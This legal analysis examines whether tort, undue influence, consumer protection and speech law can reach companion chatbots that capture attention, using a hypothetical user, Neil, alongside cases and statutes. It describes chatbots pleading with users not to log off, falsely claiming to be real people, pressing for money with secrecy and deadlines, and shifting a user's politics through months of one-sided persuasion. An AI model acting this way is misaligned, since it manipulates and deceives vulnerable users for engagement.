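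The injury is seldom in dispute in these cases, because the user has died or attempted suicide. Florida's rule on strict liability, which its courts took from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, covers physical harm to people and property. Emotional distress can support a separate claim, but only if the distress is severe and the defendant's conduct outrageous. Conway wrote that in Florida this typically requires offensive physical contact, and Sewell had interacted with the characters only on a screen. His mother also could not claim for her own distress, because the company had not directed its conduct at her and she had not been present. Since these facts did not meet Florida's standard, a chatbot that merely pleads with a user not to log off would not meet it either.

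Neil would have a claim for his lost hour of sleep only if it made him ill, and he would have none for his change of politics. The suits over delusions come closest to treating a belief as an injury, but in those cases the belief is a symptom of an illness. A psychiatrist can diagnose psychosis without taking sides in a public debate, and the standard definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that other people in the person's culture ordinarily accept, such as Neil's new opinions, which millions of voters share.

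One of the October suits involves an allegation that ChatGPT shaped a user's beliefs. Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that a person with a flourishing character was going to suffer, and that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia" (the Greek term for it) came up 32 times in three sessions. But the suit is based on Mathias's death. An adult who adopted the same bleak philosophy from the same conversations, and otherwise carried on as before, would have no injury to claim for.

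Garcia had one claim, unjust enrichment, that did not depend on what had happened to Sewell's mind or body. Such a claim makes a defendant give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. She argued that the company had taken Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, and had used the data to hold his attention and collect more. Conway allowed the claim to proceed. A similar claim would suit Neil because he could leave his politics out of it. However, Florida courts reject such claims when a valid contract covers the same subject. Garcia could disown any contract Sewell had made because he was a child, but Neil is forty-six and accepted the terms of use. Goldman also objects that nearly every business uses customers' data to bring them back, so the theory would condemn ordinary commerce.

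A change in European law will help some claimants. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which will cover products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as for physical injury, so someone whose depression a chatbot had made worse could claim without having attempted suicide. But the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, much as Conway excluded ideas, and a change in which party someone supports would not count as medically recognised damage to health.

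### Fraud

A user can sue for fraud without proving an illness, but must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the user to act on it. The user must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result, usually money.

Suppose Neil's companion chatbot tells him that it is a woman called Claire who can't pay her hospital bill, and he sends her £3,000. If somebody at the company planned this, it is ordinary fraud. If the model generated the story without anyone planning it, Neil would have to show that people at the company knew their characters made such false claims, or didn't care whether they did. Garcia alleged that many characters on Character.AI insisted they were real people when users asked. A company that received complaints about this for months and did nothing would find it harder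 to claim it didn't know.

The tailored chatbot's argument for a tax cut uses only true statements and is not fraud. Courts do treat a half-truth as false when the omission makes it misleading, as when a seller describes a cellar without mentioning that it floods. But someone who argues for a tax cut has no general duty to present the other side, and political opinions are not usually statements of fact. Even an invented immigration statistic would give Neil no claim if it only changed his vote, because he would have lost no money by believing it.

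### Undue influence

The older doctrine of undue influence fits companion chatbots better, because it concerns the abuse of trust and does not require a lie. English and American courts use it to cancel gifts, contracts and wills that one person made under another's influence. California's law on the financial abuse of older and dependent adults defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Judges consider how vulnerable the victim was, what authority the influencer seemed to have and what tactics they used, and whether the result was fair. The tactics in the statute include affection, haste, secrecy, and control over the victim's sleep or contact with other people.

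Two hypothetical companion chatbots have each talked to Neil every night for eight months and know all about his divorce. The first tells him at one in the morning that it will forget him unless he buys a £3,000 lifetime plan before sunrise, and asks him not to tell his sister. The second is just as affectionate and never asks for money, but it gradually turns him against immigration. The table applies California's four factors to both, although the statute would not protect Neil, who is 46 and healthy.

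| Factor | Companion that asks for £3,000 | Companion that only changes opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Neil is lonely and recently divorced, and the chat logs show it | The same |
| Apparent authority | He trusts it as a close friend | The same |
| Tactics | Affection, a deadline in the middle of the night and secrecy | Affection and months of one-sided argument |
| Fairness of the result | He has paid £3,000 for very little | A judge would have to assess his views on immigration |
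| What a court could undo | The purchase | Nothing |

Neil has a good argument against the first companion. If he could also show that he placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the deal was odd enough to call for an explanation, English courts would require the company to prove that he had decided freely. The company would probably reply that Neil trusted a fictional character, not the company. That reply is weak from a business that designed the character to win his trust and kept the money, but it remains untested because the leading cases all involve influence by humans.

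The doctrine also covers influence that nobody planned. In Allcard v. Skinner (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood in England whose rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission, and she gave it most of her property. The Court of Appeal thought that the gifts resulted from undue influence, even though the head of the sisterhood had acted in good faith and kept nothing for herself. The woman lost only because she waited about six years after leaving to sue. A company whose chatbot had learned through automated testing to extract gifts could therefore face a claim even if no one there meant to exploit anybody.

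But the woman in *Allcard* sued for her property. She did not seek compensation for the years she had spent obeying the sisterhood's rules, or for what it had taught her to believe. Undue influence can reach beyond money, as in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). School officials in California visited a teacher at home after he had gone about 40 hours without sleep following an arrest, and pressed him to resign immediately. An appeal court let him seek to cancel the resignation. But a resignation is a legal act, and a court can reverse it by giving the teacher his job back.

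A court has no act to reverse unless Neil acts on the opinions the second companion gave him. If it persuaded him to vote for an anti-immigration party and give it £3,000, the vote would still count, but he might recover the money. English courts can cancel a gift when someone other than the recipient exerted the influence, so this could apply even if the party knew nothing about the chatbot.

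## Can the law limit systems built to hold attention?

Neil might get his £3,000 back by claiming undue influence, but no court can return the evenings he spent talking to his chatbot. American law has one older doctrine that protects attention directly, the captive audience doctrine, under which a government may sometimes restrict speech because listeners cannot get away from it.

In Kovacs v. Cooper (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for breaking a ban on "loud and raucous" sound trucks in Trenton, New Jersey. Justice Reed pointed out that someone at home is practically helpless against a loudspeaker in the street, unlike a pedestrian, who can refuse a pamphlet. In Rowan v. Post Office (1970), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law that let householders order a company to stop sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. The householder's opinion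 was final, so no official had to judge the advertisement. Chief Justice Burger wrote that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient.

Both cases let a government protect listeners without giving listeners a right to protection. In Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak (1952), two passengers objected to the radio programmes and advertisements played on buses and streetcars in Washington, D.C. They lost, although Justice Douglas argued in dissent that people who need the bus to get to work have no choice but to listen.

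Neil can close the app in a second, so he is not captive in this sense. The residents of Trenton also disliked the noise while they were hearing it, whereas Neil enjoys the conversation at night and regrets it the next morning. The doctrine protects people who already want the speech to stop, so it does not cover attention capture, which works by making people want to continue.

*Rowan* is still a useful model. A legislature could let Neil tell the company not to message him after ten, and penalise the company if it messaged him anyway. As with the advertisements, no official would have to read the messages. But this rule would not help on the nights when Neil opens the app himself.

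### California's law on addictive feeds

California has tried to regulate design for children through its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976), which restricts "addictive feeds". A feed is addictive under the Act if it shows several pieces of media that users have made or shared, and the service chooses or ranks them using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The definition doesn't mention compulsion or hours of use. It excludes private messages and posts from creators the viewer has asked to follow, and generally excludes search results.

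A company may not give such a feed to someone it knows is under 18 unless a parent consents. From January 1, 2027, it must also assess users' ages. It must let parents limit their child's time on the feed, with a default limit of one hour a day.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the Act before it took effect. The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote in the court's opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, that an algorithm that promotes a platform's own message is probably protected speech, whereas one that just gives people what their behaviour suggests they want "probably is not expressive". Courts would need evidence about each company's algorithm to decide where it falls between these two, so NetChoice couldn't argue the point on its members' behalf. Google, Meta and TikTok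 then sued separately.

### Why the judge called the feed a mirror

On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed rules (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). The First Amendment protects expression, so the companies first had to show that personalising a feed expresses something. Each offered much the same message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting.

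Davila replied that the companies never decide what is interesting. Meta's system predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combines the predictions into a score. Suppose it predicts that one teenager has a 60% chance of watching a cat video to the end and a 20% chance of finishing a news clip, and the reverse for her neighbour. It shows her the cat video and him the news clip, without anyone at Meta having formed a view about either. Davila called the resulting feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

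The companies pointed out that their employees build these systems and chose engagement as the goal. Davila did not think choosing such a goal was expressive in itself. In effect, the companies were telling each user that something was interesting and letting the algorithm decide what it was.

They also argued that personalisation can't be separated from content moderation, which the Supreme Court had treated as expressive in *Moody*. Davila distinguished the two by when they happen. Before ranking anything, each company removes or demotes posts, such as hate speech, that break its written standards. Those standards reflect their human authors' judgments about which posts are bad. SB 976 leaves companies free to apply them and covers only the later step, in which the system uses a person's data to rank the remaining posts.

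Davila wrote less about users' rights. The companies said the Act interfered with teenagers' right to receive information, because search is a poor way to find anything among billions of videos. He answered that the Act removes no videos and that teenagers remain free to look for them.

Calvert (2026) disputes most of this reasoning in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*. He argues that programmers make an editorial choice by designing an algorithm to show people what will interest them, and that protection shouldn't depend on whether a choice carries moral weight. He also argues that the Supreme Court saw moderation and personalisation as blended in the same feeds, and that California is stopping teenagers from efficiently finding lawful material they want.

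Calvert is right that moral judgment is a poor test of expression. Brown's imagined newspaper editor, who prints whatever readers find engaging, is surely expressing something without condemning anything. But someone at the newspaper has read the articles, so Davila's reasoning is stronger where it depends on nobody having chosen the posts. Davila's answer about blending is also sound, because otherwise a company could exempt any ranking system from regulation by first removing some nudity. Calvert has the better argument on users' rights, because readers would find far fewer books in a library that locked its catalogue, even if every book were still there.

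EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting California, welcomed the order as a major blow to the companies' arguments. But the order is preliminary, and Davila noted that more evidence could change the outcome. The companies have appealed. Davila refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026), and in September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend it (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

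### Why Virginia lost and Ohio won

Virginia's SB 854 required social media companies to check whether users were under 16 and to limit those users to one hour a day on each app, though parents could change the limit. On February 27, 2026, in *NetChoice v. Jones*, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles blocked Virginia from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members.

Giles accepted that protecting children from the harms of social media is a compelling interest. But Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports that she held the law restricted speech by its content, because it exempted news, sports, entertainment, shopping and gaming sites. *Ctrl + Alt + Debate* explains that she also found it covered too much in some ways and too little in others. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media* quotes her as writing that Virginia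 may not block children's access to protected speech until parents override "a government-imposed default limit". NetChoice compares the limit to making people read a book in one-hour chunks. Virginia's attorney general promised to appeal (Nuechterlein, 2026).

Ohio's law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can use social media at all, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed it. Masnick and Gellis criticise the decision in *Netchoice stories*. The majority held that NetChoice could not assert children's rights, although a Florida judge had let Character Technologies assert its users' rights in *Garcia*. The majority still considered the First Amendment and found that the law satisfied strict scrutiny.

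| | California | Virginia | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a parent's consent | A personalised feed, for under-18s | More than an hour a day on an app, for under-16s | Any use of social media, for under-16s |
| Did the court find a restriction on protected speech? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | The state may enforce the feed rules | The state may not enforce the law against NetChoice's members | The state may enforce the law |

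The difference between California and Virginia comes mainly from what each law restricts. California's law also sets a one-hour default, but only for the personalised feed. A teenager who has used up the hour can still search for videos or watch creators she follows. Virginia's limit covered the whole app, including messages from friends and videos a teenager had searched for.

This doesn't explain the decision in Ohio, whose law restricts more speech than Virginia's. The judges there disagreed about evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down a California law on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. The Ohio majority thought the evidence on social media was better, citing the US Surgeon General and researchers who had linked it to depression. Masnick objects that the Surgeon General's report acknowledges a lack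 of causal evidence and describes benefits for some children. Judge Kevin Ritz, dissenting, thought the law could not survive strict scrutiny. A law like Ohio's should fail if states have to prove causation, but they can restrict a good deal if correlation is enough. The Sixth Circuit's decision does not bind courts in Virginia or California, so for now whether the law can limit these systems depends partly on where a child lives.

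### What injury the juries found

Users have also sued directly over attention capture. The first social media addiction suit to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood and blamed them for depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation, of which Meta was to pay 70%. It also awarded $3 million in punitive damages.

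The jury found that the companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff's mental health. The hours she had spent on the apps helped to explain how she became ill, but she had no separate claim for that time. Someone who had lost as many hours but stayed well could not have relied on the verdict.

In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties in a child safety case. The state sued under its consumer protection law, so the jury did not have to find that any particular child had become addicted or ill.

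Section 230 is the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. In August the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 addiction suits proceed without deciding whether the law protects the companies (Stanciuc, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, 2026). The same month, a New Mexico court held that Section 230 doesn't cover Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features (Crowell & Moring, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, 2026).

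Courts have been less receptive to claims from people and institutions harmed indirectly. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. Neil's two old friends, who lost his companionship to a chatbot, would have an even weaker claim than the schools.

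### Could lost time be an injury?

Neil has been sleeping an hour less each night. Over 200 nights, that comes to 200 hours, or five 40-hour working weeks. Neil would have an obvious claim against an employer who had not paid him for five weeks of work.

The law sometimes compensates people for lost time, even when they have suffered no other harm. If a shopkeeper wrongly locks someone in a storeroom for an hour, that person can sue for false imprisonment without having missed work or fallen ill. In Sturgeon v. Condor (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that air passengers who arrive at least three hours late can claim the same fixed compensation as passengers on a cancelled flight, because both have lost time. A US statute lets people claim $500 for some automated calls they never agreed to receive, however short the call.

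So lost time is not too vague or too trivial to count as an injury, but Neil spent his willingly. False imprisonment requires that the person had no reasonable way out, and Neil could have closed the app. His loss is also harder to measure than an airline delay, which can be checked against a published timetable. To work out how many hours he lost, a court would have to decide how long a divorced man of forty-six should spend talking to software, which is the sort of judgment Berlin feared officials would make.

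A limit that Neil set for himself would solve much of this problem. Suppose he tells the app in the morning to stop at ten, and it keeps talking to him until eleven, an hour too long by his own standard. A statute could award a small fixed sum each time a company ignored such a limit, and nobody would need to ask what he and the chatbot had discussed. But he might change his mind at ten. The law could let him lift the limit with a day's notice, like Andrea asking for her key. It could also let him lift it immediately, but then a persuasive chatbot might talk him into doing so.

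This would help only people who set limits, and companies would have little reason to advertise the option. Each user's loss could also be small. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply to a goodbye held people for 82 seconds longer than a neutral one. If it worked equally well every night for a year, which nobody has shown, a user would lose about eight hours. Few people would sue over that, but across ten million users it would come to more than 80 million hours. A regulator is better placed than any one user to act on small losses shared by so many people.

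### Does the mirror argument work for chatbots?

SB 976 would not apply to most of what Neil's chatbot does, because the Act covers media that users make or share, and a chatbot composes its own replies. It might apply to part of a companion app, such as a page that recommends characters made by other users based on whom Neil has talked to before. A legislature could write a broader law, but it would have trouble defending a restriction on the replies themselves by calling them a mirror.

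Davila's argument depended on the blank. A social media company relies on other people to supply the videos and an algorithm to pick them, whereas a chatbot company's own system writes the sentences. If that company has also trained the model to prefer certain answers, as in EFF's example about climate change, the company itself has helped fill in the blank.

The order also contains a comparison that favours chatbot companies. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records in marketing. The platforms cited it to defend their use of personal data. Davila replied that the drug companies already had a message and used the data to make it more persuasive, whereas a personalised feed could contain anything. The tailored chatbot is much more like the drug company, because it uses Neil's fear of debt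 to argue for a tax cut.

Users' rights are also harder to dismiss with chatbots than with personalised feeds. A teenager without a personalised feed can search for the same videos, but if a law stops a chatbot from answering a user's question about immigration, the user can't look up the answer it would have written. The user could read something else on the subject, but that would also be true if the state banned a book.

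The law firm Crowell & Moring reasonably warns that a generative AI feature may lose the protection of Section 230, since no other user wrote the words. Its other warning, that the feature risks losing First Amendment protection as its output becomes more original, seems wrong. The platforms lost because Davila thought they were expressing nothing of their own, so original output should strengthen a company's First Amendment claim.

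A chatbot's words come closest to simply reflecting a user's views when it flatters him. The flattering chatbot would praise whatever Neil thought about immigration, so the company behind it has no opinion on the subject. But the chatbot still tells him something in words, and courts protect plenty of insincere praise. Nelson left room for doubt by calling artificial intelligence "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

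The mirror argument works better for features around the conversation, such as alerts. Suppose the app predicts when Neil is most likely to come back and alerts him then. Choosing 11.40 p.m. over 9 p.m. expresses no opinion. But a court could still strike down a badly drafted limit on alerts. SB 976 originally restricted alerts to children overnight and during school hours, and Davila blocked that part in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He thought the rule was meant to stop alerts from distracting children at school or waking them at night, according to California Insider's *Federal court partially blocks California law tackling minors social media addiction*. Yet other apps, such as ESPN's, could still send alerts at those times, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal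 court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*. California did not appeal on this point. A rule for chatbots would be more likely to survive in court if it covered every app that sends alerts, or if it followed *Rowan* and let each user decide.

The wording of such rules also matters. Nelson held that California could not stop platforms from showing children how many likes a post had received, because the ban depended on what the platform was telling them. A law that forbade an app to tell Neil he had chatted for 90 days in a row would have the same weakness. But Nelson upheld a rule that hid children's posts from strangers by default. That rule applied regardless of what the posts said, and the court accepted that it could protect children's mental health by reducing screen time and habit-forming use.

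Training for engagement, which can produce pleas that nobody planned, is the most important practice to which the argument might apply. A law could forbid companies to reward systems for longer conversations while leaving them free to train for accuracy, good manners or even a political outlook. Davila's view that choosing engagement as a goal is not in itself expressive would support such a law.

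A company could reply that every training goal changes what a model says, so banning one goal bans the speech it would have produced. A court that accepted this might still uphold the rule under intermediate scrutiny, since the rule favours no topic or opinion. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a company barred from rewarding a model for the minutes users spend with it could reward high ratings or return visits instead, which may produce much the same replies. Even with the training records, an inspector would have to decide whether a reward for "satisfaction" was really a reward for keeping users longer.

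These laws all protect children, so they don't cover Neil, who is forty-six. Davila's main argument also applies to adults, because the user's age doesn't change whether a feed expresses anything. But adults have stronger rights to receive speech, and they have no parent to give or refuse consent for them. A law for adults would have to let Neil consent for himself, which he might do with one tap at eleven at night.

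## What does consumer protection law reach, and where does it stop?

Consumer protection law already covers adults like Neil, and a regulator can enforce it without showing that anyone fell ill. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by businesses, and every state has a similar law. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions in disputes involving AI and found that 45% of individuals' claims used consumer protection statutes, more than any other kind of law. It concluded that outcomes depended less on where AI had caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

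### Deception and unfairness

Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and the FTC has to prove only one. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a representation or leaves something out.
2. This is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or their conduct towards it.

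The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. If the company aims a claim at a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

A practice can be unfair even if every statement in it is true. But the federal statute requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". Its example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs.

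The agency had a political reason to say so. In 1978 its staff had proposed banning television advertising to young children, and the *Washington Post* mocked the FTC as a "national nanny". Congress then stopped it from using unfairness to write that rule. The 1980 statement reassured Congress that officials would not regulate taste, and in 1994 Congress put the three-part test into the statute. The FTC still recognized some emotional harm in extreme cases with a tangible injury, citing the ban on debt collectors' harassing late-night phone calls. It also accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

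### When a subscriber says goodnight

Suppose Neil pays $20 a month for the pleading chatbot. When he says goodnight, it answers, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." De Freitas and colleagues use this line to illustrate the replies they studied.

The line is a false representation because the same software talks to many other people. The company would reply that no reasonable adult takes a fictional character literally. That defense works well for most users, but it is weaker when the company seeks out lonely customers and tells them the character is real in some sense. Replika's listing in Google's app store described it as "The AI companion who cares". The FTC could ask how a reasonable lonely person would understand the plea after reading that.

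Materiality is easier to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and staying in a conversation is arguably conduct regarding the product. But Neil may know that software can't miss him and still feel guilty about leaving, in which case the plea has not misled him. And a hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say may be true. Deception law could therefore cover some pleas but miss the tactic that kept people chatting longest in the goodbye experiment.

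A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but Neil would have trouble showing injury. He pays the same $20 however long he talks, so he loses only a few minutes to the plea and feels some guilt, which the FTC ordinarily disregards. The FTC could instead add up the minutes lost by millions of users. In 2016 a federal judge held that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for purchases their children made in apps, and counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as part of the injury. Those parents had already lost money, though, and did not enjoy seeking refunds, whereas users may enjoy the extra minutes of conversation.

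The injury must also be one Neil can't reasonably avoid, and he can close the app. The FTC could answer that the plea makes closing it feel cruel, and point to the people in the experiment who wrote back just to repeat that they were leaving. A judge might sympathise and still find that an adult can reasonably be expected to close the app.

The FTC's strongest argument would be about benefits, because it would have to weigh only the benefits of the plea to stay, not those of having a companion. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer, and Flourish, the wellbeing app in the study, operated without such tactics.

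The case changes if Neil is cancelling his subscription when the chatbot begs him to stay, and he pays for another month. He has then lost $20, which is an ordinary financial injury. A separate federal statute requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop the charges, and the FTC can seek penalties if they don't. The company could still argue that one plea doesn't make cancelling difficult, but that argument would be much weaker if the chatbot pleaded five times before accepting the cancellation.

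### When the user pays nothing

Companion apps also make money from people who do not subscribe. According to De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app in their study except Flourish sold premium extras. If Neil uses a free version, his extra minutes may earn the company money even if he buys nothing.

Neil is still a consumer, and the FTC has often acted against free services. Its deception case would hardly change, because a false claim can be material without a sale. Unfairness would be harder to prove than it was for the subscriber, because Neil paid no fee and the company's advertising income is not in itself a loss to him. He can also leave without giving up anything he has paid for. If the FTC won, it could order the company to stop, but it would have nothing to refund to him, and it generally can't fine a company for a first breach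 of the basic ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

The FTC's 2014 case against JDI Dating, an English company, shows when consumer protection law is more likely to protect someone using a service for free. People who joined the company's dating sites for free received flirtatious messages from invented profiles and had to pay to reply. The FTC alleged deception, and the company agreed to pay about $616,000. A companion chatbot would be doing something similar if it misled Neil about who or what was writing, answered his goodbye by offering a selfie, and then charged him to see it. If he refused to pay but stayed up for half an hour wondering about the selfie, he would have no comparable loss.

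Neil would also struggle to sue on his own behalf. No private person can sue under the FTC's statute. State laws often let consumers sue, but California's unfair competition law, for example, requires them to have lost money or property.

### What regulators have sued over

The FTC has brought several cases over dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer or impair users' choices. States have begun to use their own consumer laws against chatbot companies.

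| Case | What the company allegedly did | Injury alleged |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and Vonage (2022) | Made it hard to cancel a phone service | Charges for a service people no longer wanted |
| FTC and Epic Games (2022) | Used confusing buttons in the game *Fortnite* | Purchases players had not intended |
| FTC and Amazon (2023) | Enrolled people in Prime without clear consent and obstructed cancellation | Unwanted subscription fees |
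| Utah and Snap (2025) | Offered children addictive features and a chatbot that gave dangerous advice | Harm to children's health and safety |
| Kentucky and Character Technologies (2026) | Presented companion chatbots as safe for children | Exposure to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm |

The FTC settled with Vonage for $100 million, Epic Games for $245 million and Amazon for $2.5 billion. In each case, it could trace the design to charges on customers' accounts. A goodbye plea, like Amazon's cancellation pages, puts pressure on someone who has decided to leave, but most goodbyes do not involve a charge.

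Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026. Uthmeier has accused the company of facilitating the mass shooting at Florida State University, so the main harm he alleges there is physical. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he also wants a new law that would heavily fine companies whose chatbots participate in crimes and make them pay victims. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the lawsuit to be a model for other plaintiffs, whether or not Florida wins. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October relied mostly on the company's claims about safety. That is a conventional deception theory, since a false promise about safety can affect whether parents let a child use the product.

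The FTC has moved more slowly on companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about them. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that the agency can use such orders for a broad study without bringing an enforcement case. The FTC's questions included how the companies test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. The answers on engagement might reveal whether a company knew that its chatbot's pleas kept people online.

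Nine months later the inquiry had produced no public findings. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that a report was coming and would inform enforcement, but signalled that the agency would be cautious at first. In January 2025, when he was a commissioner, he opposed referring a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, partly on First Amendment grounds.

The FTC has since begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts, but news reports did not identify the conduct involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

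### Europe's ban on aggressive practices

European consumer law deals with pressure more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading practices, much as American law does, and also forbids aggressive ones. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and so leads that consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

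The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A guilt trip can qualify. In a 2019 case about the telecoms company Orange Polska, the EU's Court of Justice considered couriers who brought contracts to customers' homes and waited for a signature. The court said that waiting was not aggressive in itself, but that a courier might exert undue influence by saying that his employer would mark him down if the customer didn't sign. The chatbot's plea works in much the same way, by making Neil responsible for what happens to the one asking.

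The company would argue that an average consumer would log off. EU law describes this person as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which does not seem to fit someone who apologises to software at midnight. But the Court accepted in a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca that cognitive biases can affect even an average consumer. The directive also lets a court consider the average member of a group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could have foreseen the effect on that group. That list does not include divorce or loneliness. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes redefining the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online.

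Neil's case also needs a transactional decision, which the directive defines as a decision about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court extended the definition to closely related decisions, such as entering a shop. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission, the EU's executive, also included a decision to keep using an online service, for instance by scrolling through a feed. National courts do not have to follow the guidance, but if they follow it, the plea could be an aggressive practice even when Neil pays nothing.

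The directive's list of practices that are always banned includes two that resemble the plea. A trader may not tell consumers that his job or livelihood will be in danger unless they buy. A salesman visiting someone's home may not ignore a request to leave, whether or not he sells anything. Neither ban covers a chatbot that ignores a goodnight, because the first requires an attempted sale and the second a personal visit. But the second shows that EU lawmakers have already treated refusing to leave when asked as wrong in itself.

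### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The regulation would apply directly in every member state, and the Commission could enforce some of it with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions. The rules would not apply until 12 months after they entered into force, so Neil can't rely on them now.

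The proposal would help Neil in several ways. It expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). It also recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which might cover a recent divorce if it was serious enough to impair his judgment. And it forbids traders to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A chatbot's interface is mostly conversation, so this ban could plausibly apply to what the chatbot says when Neil tries to leave.

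According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, a more detailed leaked draft banned constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they had already made and had specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. The proposal also regulates "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this text and the Commission's proposed KIDS Act are the first to use the term in the operative provisions of EU legislation.

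The technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the Commission is confusing addiction with attention. It asks whether gripping books and television are addictive too, if a feature is addictive because it leads to "excessive" use. This is a fair objection to a general standard, but it is less persuasive against a ban on pressing people to stay after they have said goodbye, because that ban doesn't depend on how much use is excessive.

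Digital rights campaigners object that the proposal leaves too much to users, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The leaked draft relied partly on letting people turn off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. If the law treats pleas the same way, Neil will have to find the setting and turn them off himself.

### Are time and data a kind of payment?

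American and European consumer law mainly protect what people buy and the accounts they hold. But Neil arguably gives his evenings and his personal data in exchange for a free chatbot. EU law has partly accepted this argument. A 2019 directive gives people contractual rights over digital services they receive in exchange for personal data, and the Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act counts lost time as a harm. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the assessment estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of that time.

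The reply works for attention capture. If continued use is a transactional decision, an EU regulator can object to the tactic that prolonged it without showing that it led to a purchase. In the United States, the FTC could make a similar argument about lost time, but it would have to persuade a court that Neil could not reasonably have avoided the loss.

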